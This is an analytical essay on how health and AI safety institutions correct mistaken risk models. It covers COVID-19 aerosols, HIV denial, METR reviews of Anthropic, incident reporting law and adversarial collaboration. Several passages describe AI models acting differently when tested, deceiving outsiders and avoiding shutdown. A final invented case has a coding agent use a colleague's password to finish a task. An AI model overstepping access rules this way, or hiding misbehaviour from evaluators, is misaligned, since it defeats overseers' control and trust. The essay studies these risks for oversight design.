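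OpenAI's decision on persuasion does not qualify as a correction of a risk estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 findings came too late to justify a decision made in April 2025, and they give more reason for concern about persuasion. The decision may still have been a sensible choice about which dangers belong in a framework for catastrophes. But under the old framework, a finding that AI could outperform champion debaters might have led to a higher rating and stricter precautions, whereas no score on a persuasion test has any such effect under the new one. The public record does not show whether commercial pressure played a part.

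Anthropic's rewriting was a retreat in that the company gave up a strict promise, and it did not justify the change by claiming that catastrophe had become less likely. Whether the retreat was justified depends on facts that outsiders mostly lack, such as how close Anthropic was to having to pause and how its competitors would have responded. Anthropic could still answer the third question by saying which actions by its rivals or by governments would lead it to restore the old promise.

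## Does the comparison between COVID-19 and AI hold?

The slow correction of the droplet model does not by itself show that AI safety institutions will be slow to correct their own mistakes. That conclusion needs an argument from analogy:

1. In 2020 the WHO and British health agencies held a mistaken causal model of how COVID-19 spreads.
2. Their high evidential threshold for airborne transmission, and their gatekeeping, slowed its correction.
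3. AI safety institutions also rely on causal models that may be wrong, and they also set thresholds and decide whose evidence counts.
4. AI safety institutions are therefore liable to similar delays.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the philosopher Paul Bartha's method for judging an argument by analogy, which is better than counting similarities. The method has two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, here COVID-19. Second, the new case, here AI, must not differ in a way that would break that connection. For example, viruses have genes and AI models do not, but that difference doesn't affect whether a committee listens to outsiders.

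### Testing the premises

Health agencies played down the risk of inhaling the virus in everyday life, and in that sense their model was mistaken. Scientists still disagree about which route causes most infections, so it is not clear whether the agencies were wrong about that too.

It is harder to show that thresholds and gatekeeping slowed the correction. Respirators were scarce, the early evidence was thin, and the WHO was reluctant to announce a change of mind. Any of these could have delayed it without gatekeeping. The best evidence that standards of proof mattered is that officials applied them unequally. In *Meta-rational failure (and success) in the covid crisis*, the essayist David Chapman argues that the agencies' main error was misjudging what should count as evidence, and that they demanded proof of airborne spread while treating droplet spread as a fact. A general shortage of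 evidence should have made them unsure of both. Chapman adds that in August 2026 the CDC's page on how influenza spreads still did not mention airborne spread, despite extensive evidence for it. These examples support the view that unequal standards contributed to the delay, but not that they caused most of it.

AI safety institutions share these features only in part. Gatekeeping is at least as strong, since developers choose who may test their unreleased models. The evidence required for action varies more. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, while the WHO's advisers wanted proof of one. But in July 2026, Anthropic relied largely on its models' own writing when it accepted that they had believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim 41 days later, so a mistaken explanation that suits an institution does not always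 last long.

AI safety institutions could therefore be slow to correct a mistake for some of the same reasons that delayed correction in the dispute over airborne COVID-19, but the premises do not support a prediction that correction will take two years.

### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks that comparisons between biological risk and AI risk are usually misleading. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* he sets out three differences:

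- A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which scientists increasingly understand. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, governments and economies as well.
- Health agencies have decades of practice in fighting epidemics and preventing laboratory accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Precautions against AI are mostly theoretical.
- Doctors know which diseases to report and where to report them. AI developers have no comparable standards, and nobody has the job of receiving their reports.

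The last point has dated somewhat, since the EU and California now regulate developers' safety frameworks.

Some readers disputed the details. One pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood, because the answer to most practical questions is "it depends". Manheim replied that immunologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to find out, such as laboratory tests followed by trials. He wrote that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment is a weak check on later misuse.

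A more basic reply was that whether two things are similar depends on what is being discussed. The commenter said that he and Manheim would be much alike in a discussion of anatomy and perhaps quite different in one about films. A difference matters, he argued, only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. Manheim largely accepted the logic, but answered that many people do not reason so carefully. He was happy to say that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early against exponential growth, but he objected to sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

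The commenter is right about how to judge an analogy, and Bartha's conditions lead to the same answer. Manheim is probably right about how people use analogies. But he compares the dangers of COVID-19 and AI, while the argument about delay compares the institutions that study those dangers. The differences he identifies affect that argument indirectly. If AI can cause harm in many more ways, institutions need more risk models, and more of those will be wrong. Weak standards leave developers with fewer old rules to undo, but also with fewer ways for bad news to reach someone who will act on it.

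*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers a more general defence of imperfect comparisons. It reviews 43 works that use the history of nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI, and finds that many of their uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. A comparison can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. For example, one work concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It warns that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, so they could be expected to find the comparison useful. Her review also does not show how often the lessons drawn from such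 analogies are correct.

### Differences that affect how long a mistake lasts

The physics of aerosols has not changed since William Wells studied falling drops in the 1930s, so his results still applied in 2020. AI systems change with each release, so a risk model that is right about one system can be wrong about the next. This makes an institution more likely to be relying on a mistaken model at any given time, even if it has corrected that model before. A developer can also dismiss an alarming result because it came from an older version.

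Suppose a developer releases a new system every four months, and each release has a one in ten chance of making a correct risk model wrong. The risk model will stay right for about 40 months on average. If the developer then takes a year to correct it, the developer will rely on a wrong model about 23% of the time. If the correction takes six weeks, the figure falls to about 3%. Fast correction therefore matters more in AI than in a field where an institution has to find the right answer only once.

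Unlike a virus, an AI system may also change its behavior when it is being tested. If it behaves well only in tests, the results will keep supporting a mistaken belief that it is safe, which makes that mistake more likely to last.

AI developers own the evidence about their models, and outsiders cannot check an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Mistakes are most likely to last when they suit the developer, because a developer that wants to find its own error can do so quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026.

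No body in AI has the WHO's authority, and researchers disagree about the most basic questions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, and calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. It argues that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Other researchers consider loss of control one of the gravest dangers. This disagreement makes it less likely that one mistaken model will dominate the field, as the droplet model did in infection control. But a mistake may survive more easily inside a single company, which can find experts who agree with it. The aerosol scientists knew whom they had to persuade, while critics of an AI risk model may have to persuade a dozen developers.

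Finally, some of the harms feared from AI have never happened, whereas investigators of COVID-19 had new outbreaks to study every week. No one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason experts still disagree about how worried to be. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, compares AI with antibiotic resistance, which Fleming described in his 1945 Nobel lecture, years before its worst effects. Stewart finds that even antibiotic resistance gave people more reliable feedback than AI does. Without cases to check them against, mistaken models are more likely to last, whether they understate or exaggerate the risk.

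Mistakes about common failures are easier to find. The Knight essay describes software from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Hospital use exposed the mistake when the software missed two-thirds of cases. Developers cannot wait for ordinary use to reveal a mistake about catastrophes.

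### Hindsight and the case of HIV

The aerosol scientists are well known because they were right. Suppose an agency receives 100 challenges to its risk models, five of which are right, and rejects four of those five and 90 of the other 95. A historian who studies only the four will conclude that the agency suppresses the truth, although only about 4% of the challenges it rejected were right. The agency has a serious problem because it rejects most of the correct challenges, but it can't solve this by accepting every challenge it has rejected.

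In 1987 the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV did not cause AIDS. He was a professor at Berkeley and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, writes that his standing gave the claim immediate credibility. The Los Angeles Times (1993) credited him as the first to map the genes of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. He blamed AIDS on drug use, and later also on AZT, a drug prescribed to people with HIV.

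Duesberg complained of exclusion, as the aerosol scientists later did. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that journals published more than 10,000 papers a year for the "virus-AIDS establishment" and none for "heretics" like him. His critics also dismissed him as an outsider. Karetnikov (2015), in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, objects that neither Duesberg nor other prominent deniers had worked on HIV or AIDS. Neither credentials nor complaints of exclusion could have shown whether Duesberg or the aerosol scientists were right.

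Most AIDS researchers ignored Duesberg, but in 1993 a team in San Francisco tested his drug explanation and rejected it. Duesberg told the Los Angeles Times that the researchers had spent eight years on "the wrong hypothesis". The journal Science then spent three months examining his claims. Duesberg accepted that people with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly, offered the best test. Many of them had caught HIV from clotting products made from donated blood. Some of Duesberg's supporters blame the products themselves, but in that case patients without HIV who received them should have developed AIDS too. According to AIDSTruth's *Science Magazine Special News Report*, the journal found abundant evidence that HIV caused disease and death in people with haemophilia. Karetnikov also cites laboratory workers who fell ill after accidents with purified HIV. Genetic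 sequencing matched the virus in their blood to the virus they had handled.

South African president Thabo Mbeki took the challenge seriously and invited Duesberg to debate it in 2000. Smith cites estimates that 330,000 people died and 35,000 babies were born with HIV between 2000 and 2005 because the government did not use existing treatments.

Three questions could have helped people to tell the two challenges apart at the time.

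| Question | Aerosol scientists | Duesberg |
|---|---|---|
| Did new evidence support the challenge? | Yes, within the first year, from a bus outbreak and live virus in hospital air | No, studies of drug users and haemophiliacs went against it |
| Did the challengers gather evidence of their own? | Yes, for example by releasing a tracer gas in the Guangzhou restaurant | No, according to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books, which says he reinterpreted existing research |
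| What would it have cost to act on the challenge if it was wrong? | Little for open windows, more for respirators | Many lives, if people stopped protecting or treating themselves |

In the first weeks, only the last question would have had a clear answer. The aerosol scientists' petition of April 2020 also relied heavily on reinterpreting known outbreaks, so an official might reasonably have been unsure about its science. But most of the scientists were asking for additional precautions, while Duesberg's theory implied that people could drop existing ones. Richard Horton warned in his essay that if HIV did not cause AIDS, advice about safer sex would become meaningless. Duesberg called this an argument from fear. He was right that the warning was not evidence about the cause of AIDS, but it was a very good reason to require near certainty before changing the advice.

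Asking what type of study supported each challenge would have been less helpful. Anyone who looked only at that could have accepted the claims for ivermectin, a drug for parasites, and rejected those of the aerosol scientists. Supporters of ivermectin had randomised trials, the kind of evidence the WHO ranked highest. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes one of the largest, which seemed to show that the drug cut deaths by more than 90% but was later withdrawn. Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, analysed four trials of whether the drug prevents infection. They rated one as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high risk of bias, and found no significant benefit.

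### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about handling evidence carry over best, because they do not depend on how a virus behaves and would be sound even if the WHO had been right about droplets. An AI safety institution can ask whether it holds its own risk model to the same standard of proof as a rival model, and whether it judges each weak but independent finding without counting the earlier ones. It can also take easy precautions before it is ready to assert that a danger exists.

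COVID-19 is a poor guide to how long a mistake about AI will last, or to whether it will understate or overstate the danger. The droplet model understated a danger, so someone who had studied only that case might assume that the more alarming side is usually right. The case also cannot show how often institutions resist a correct challenge, since people study it because the institutions failed. AI has no close equivalent to the campaign to persuade one central authority, or to a stable physical fact on which the evidence could gradually converge.

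An analogy can also become entrenched, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that researchers may go on producing data that conform to a misleading one. Rethinking AIDS, which grew out of a group Duesberg belonged to, interpreted the pandemic in terms of its earlier dispute about AIDS. Smith reports that the group called COVID-19 "the new AIDS" and suggested that the coronavirus did not cause the disease.

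## Reforms that could speed correction

A committee needs different members or rules if it dismisses good evidence, and access to the evidence if it never receives it. Each reform below addresses one or two causes of delay. Some would also make it easier to replace a correct risk model with a wrong one.

### Cautious defaults and broader panels

Hallett (2026) made ten recommendations about health care in a pandemic, and the first concerns the people who write infection-control guidance. She wants the UK government to have a body like the IPC Cell ready to convene at the start of any future pandemic, with four requirements:

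- It has clear lines of responsibility and a role defined in advance.
- Its members come from several disciplines and include experts in the science of viral transmission as well as clinicians.
- Its guidance accounts for every plausible route of transmission "until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes".
- The guidance explains the reasons for the precautions it recommends.

Hallett also wants the four nations' health bodies to review their infection-control manuals so that staff judge risk by how easily the disease spreads and what the room is like, as well as by whether a patient is having a particular procedure. Hospitals would then rely less on the list of aerosol-generating procedures, which had led them to treat washing a coughing patient as safe.

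The third requirement reverses the burden of proof. In 2020 the aerosol scientists had to show that the virus was airborne before airborne spread counted for much in the guidance. Under Hallett's default, anyone who wanted to leave out the airborne route would have to show that it could be ignored. This default would have removed the delay while advisers waited for direct proof.

But a committee that considered airborne spread implausible outside special procedures could follow the recommendation and still issue the 2020 guidance. The default therefore depends on the second requirement, because someone on the committee has to know enough physics to argue that the route is plausible. Even that may not be enough, since the WHO invited Yuguo Li to join its advisers and was still slow to change its public advice.

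A panel that published its members' estimates, or at least a minority opinion, would preserve information that is lost in a vote. Suppose nine members think there is a 5% chance that a virus is airborne and three think the chance is 60%. They would vote nine to three against airborne spread, and the guidance might then omit it. But the average of their estimates is about 19%, which is high enough to justify opening windows.

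Critics say the Inquiry left the main practical question open. In a statement published by BOHS, CATA objects that the Inquiry called for more research on respirators when FFP3s are already standard in the NHS for other airborne diseases. CATA is a party to the dispute, and the trial evidence on respirators is less clear than its statement suggests, but CATA has identified a real gap. Hallett's default applies to routes of transmission and not to equipment, so a hospital can accept that a virus may be airborne and keep issuing surgical masks because nobody has proved that respirators work better on a ward.

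Third, she recommends that governments and employers make respirators easier to provide by increasing the number of people qualified to test their fit, and that they review this number every three years. Paying for this between pandemics is a large part of the cost of a cautious default, because a hospital without testers cannot follow the guidance.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, almost six months after the report, sets out how ministers considered all ten recommendations and what they plan to do next. The government also tracks its progress on a public dashboard, linked from the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page. The Hazards Campaign had asked in June for binding law instead of guidance. A law would be harder to ignore than a recommendation,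 but slower to correct if it contained a mistake.

An AI company could apply the same default to the causes of an incident. Under this default, Anthropic would have kept treating recklessness in the model as a plausible cause in July 2026, and taken precautions against it while it sealed its test environments.

### Outside review with access

Developers control the evidence about their models. One remedy is to let an outside evaluator see the private evidence and publish a judgment on it.

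In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

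In this invented example, a developer and a reviewer agree that the current model is safe but disagree about why. The reasons matter because a risk that is low only because a model's capabilities are limited may rise in more capable models.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
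| Chance that the safeguards would then fail | 20% | 50% |
| Resulting risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the next model's chance in the second row is 50% | 0.5% | 5% |

They agree exactly on the current model's risk, but their estimates for the next model differ tenfold. A reviewer who reported only "we agree that the risk is low" would have hidden that difference. Anthropic opens its argument with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among the report's limitations. If METR is right, Anthropic should recheck that claim first whenever it trains a stronger model.

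METR worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

Review can also improve a document while it is still in use. METR (2026) assessed a report by Anthropic, dated 11 February, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a revised version 20 days later. METR reviewed both versions, explained how its two reviews differed, and promised another if changes to the public text affected its opinion. Preparing for review can also expose mistakes. For example, Anthropic found its fourth testing incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

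These reviews take staff time, risk leaks and depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. The terms of the wider assessment that METR published in November protected readers better. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure rule places very little burden on a developer and should be standard.

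Wider access left some questions open because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together. Access can let outsiders judge a developer's evidence too, but it does not make that evidence any stronger.

### Investigation separated from blame

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

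The US then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA got the job because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

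The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and its conclusions cannot legally be used in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers because they know the aircraft best, but the Board writes the analysis itself. The Department of Transportation then has 90 days to respond formally to the Board's recommendations.

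This arrangement addresses the delay caused when people who know what went wrong are afraid to say so. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, so we can't tell from accident figures how much the reporting system contributed. The TWA crash is more direct evidence, because another airline already had a warning that could have helped the crew.

Even a good investigation needs someone willing to act on its findings. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed in its risk model that pilots would recognise such a failure and respond within seconds. In December the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed. It had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying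 while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing total deaths to 346.

Current law on AI incidents borrows aviation's duty to report but little of its separation between investigating and punishing.

| | US aviation | EU AI Act | California's SB-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
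| Deadline | Immediately | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | An investigator that cannot punish | The AI Office, part of the Commission, which can impose fines | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What the public sees | A full report on major accidents | No general duty to publish | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |

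California's four categories cover:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

None of these clearly covers the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, in which nobody is known to have been hurt and the models deceived outsiders. SB-53 mostly requires reports after people have been harmed, but to correct a risk model before a disaster, an investigator would most need reports of near misses like these.

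The EU has not yet decided how to treat the 2026 incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed in October that the AI Office was looking into them. By 6 December the European Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

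The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it is unclear whether the law applies. The AI Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves, and Anthropic went on to search its records for more. If disclosure leads directly to a fine, the next company will have a reason to search less thoroughly. But a company that faces no penalty for harming strangers has less reason to seal its test environments. In aviation, the FAA can punish an airline, but a separate body investigates why an accident happened. The EU could similarly give investigations to a body that cannot issue fines, and punish concealment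 much more heavily than a mistake the company reported promptly.

Such a body would need investigators who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more than it could. Some careless conduct would also go unpunished. For now, private organisations do much of this work. In September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR can supply some of this information, but only from companies that agree to give it access.

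### Commitments made in advance

An institution that waits to see a result before deciding what it means can nearly always find a reason to keep its risk model. Writing down beforehand which result would change which rule makes this harder to do. It also makes the earlier test for telling a correction from a retreat much easier to apply.

Medical research offers some evidence that this works. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart and lung trials funded by the US government before and after 2000, when researchers began to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones (8%). Other changes in the trials may have contributed, but this fall is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing the outcome that looked best.

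Fixed review dates deal with a different delay, in which an old rule stays in place because nobody gets round to reconsidering it. Several of Hallett's recommendations include a review every three years. That interval is reasonable for counting fit testers, but a developer that releases a model every four months would release nine between reviews. AI rules therefore need to be reviewed after events such as a new model or a serious incident, as well as on fixed dates. Similarly, the Hazards Campaign wants a compulsory review of workplace protection when important new evidence appears.

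The most ambitious version is a "living" guideline, which a standing team updates as evidence arrives. Early in the pandemic, Australian clinical groups updated their national treatment guidelines for COVID-19 every week. A standing team can add each study to the earlier ones instead of judging every weak report separately. Such a team costs more than a committee that meets occasionally, because its members have to keep searching for evidence even when there is little to find. Frequent updates don't help if the team leaves out the relevant experts, as the WHO did with its continually updated guideline.

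An institution can also abandon its commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A commitment is more credible if breaking it has consequences for the institution, for example because an outside body holds a copy and must publish an explanation of any change.

Some rules could expire automatically unless someone renews them. This suits a precaution that may prove unnecessary, such as a filter that blocks harmless biology questions. It is risky if the danger is severe, because protection would lapse through neglect. In that case, a stricter rule should replace the original when it expires. For example, an AI agent's permission to work unsupervised could end after six months unless the developer showed that it was still safe.

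### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what its results would mean. This makes it harder for the losing side to blame the method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea and used it to resolve a dispute about his own work. He had found that daily happiness stopped rising once income passed a certain level, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among the least happy fifth or so.

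The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts on AI and related risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

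Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions the participants identified was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected that learning the answer would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

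The project did show where the two groups disagreed. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute therefore came from different views of how soon AI might do great harm and how complete the harm would be, not simply from misunderstanding.

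Kahneman and Killingsworth had detailed data on a narrow question, while the forecasters were arguing about an event that might happen decades later. AI safety institutions should therefore try adversarial collaboration on narrow questions first. AISI and Anthropic, for example, could use it to settle their disagreement about why newer Claude models behave better. They could agree on a set of tasks with and without clues that the model is being tested, state what difference in behaviour they would expect under each explanation, and have a third team run the experiment. This would take some staff time, and it would only work if both sides could accept a result they didn't like.

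### The danger of revising too readily

In May 2020 The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients which suggested that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine increased deaths. Three days later the WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. Outside researchers then found implausible figures in the study's data, and the company that supplied the data would not let independent auditors see the full set. The WHO resumed that arm on 3 June, and the journal retracted the study the next day. Two weeks later the WHO stopped testing the drug because results from proper trials showed it did not reduce deaths.

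The organisation that took nearly 21 months to call the virus airborne had changed its position on a drug within days, based on a study whose data nobody could check. The resulting pause did little damage because it was short and easy to reverse. A worldwide ban based on the same study would have been harder to undo.

Even when results are reported honestly, an institution that reacts to each one can mistake chance variation for a change in risk. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and the developer tests it every month with 100 runs. The developer tightens its rules if it sees eight or more failures and relaxes them if it sees two or fewer. Each test has about a 25% chance of triggering a rule change, so the developer will change its rules about three times a year even though the model stays the same. With 400 runs a month and the same percentage thresholds, the chance per test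 falls below 1%.

Larger tests are the best solution where the developer has the resources to run them. Requiring two alarming results in a row also helps, but it slows the response to a real problem. In the example with 100 runs, the chance of two consecutive false alarms is under 2%. If the model's failure rate doubled to 10%, one test would raise the alarm 79% of the time, but two consecutive tests would both raise it only 63% of the time.

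A sensible compromise is to respond to the first alarming result with a precaution that is easy to reverse and wait for confirmation before changing the risk model or relaxing a protection. Staff will have to put up with some restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary, and they may stop taking new ones seriously if the institution doesn't lift the old ones promptly.

### From first anomaly to changed rule

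In this invented case, a developer lets its coding agent work unsupervised overnight. According to the developer's risk model, the agent breaks access rules only when it loses track of them, which can happen in long tasks. One morning an engineer finds that the agent used a colleague's password to finish a job.

1. On day 1 the engineer reports this to an incident team that has no say over anyone's pay or promotion. The team saves the complete records and tells an outside evaluator. The developer makes all stored passwords expire overnight, which is a small burden and useful whatever the cause.
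2. By day 3 the team has written down a rival explanation, which is that the agent cares more about finishing its task than about permission. It gives this a 30% chance of being right and gives forgetting the other 70%. The evaluator thinks the rival is more likely and helps to design the test.
3. Before the test, they agree what each outcome would change. If the rival's probability rises above 50%, the agent will lose unsupervised access to shared systems. Above 80%, the developer will rewrite its risk model and release rules. Below 10%, the temporary measures will end.
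4. By day 10 the team has rerun the agent 400 times from just before the breach. In half the runs, a reminder of the rule is the last thing the agent reads. If it had only forgotten, the reminder should stop nearly all the breaches. The team and the evaluator have agreed that a fall of less than half has a probability of 0.8 under the rival explanation and 0.1 under forgetting. In the event, breaches fall only from 40% of runs to 30%.
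5. Taken at face value, this result has a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the rival to 77%. But the team had allowed a one in four chance that the reruns were too artificial to be informative. That lowers the ratio to about 3.6 and the probability to 61%. The agent loses its unsupervised access.
6. By day 30 the evaluator has searched the records of real work, which do not share the weakness of the reruns. Most of the earlier breaches it finds happened soon after the agent had read the rule. Allowing for doubts, both sides give this a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the rival to 86%.
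7. On day 45 the developer publishes its new risk model, the evidence against the old one and any dissenting opinions. Agents may now hold only the passwords their task requires, and every new model must pass a test in which breaking an access rule would help it finish. The developer will reconsider the rule after two successive models complete 300 varied runs each without a breach, and will review it in any case after three months.

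If the reminder had instead stopped nearly all the breaches, the rival's probability would have fallen to about 13%. That is still too high to end the temporary measures, so they would have stayed in place until the evaluator had checked the real records.

The probabilities in step 4 are judgments that the developer's staff might dispute. Someone who put them at 0.5 and 0.2 would reach only 44% after the reruns and 76% after the search of real records. With those figures, the agent would have lost its access about three weeks later, and the developer would have needed another test before rewriting its risk model.
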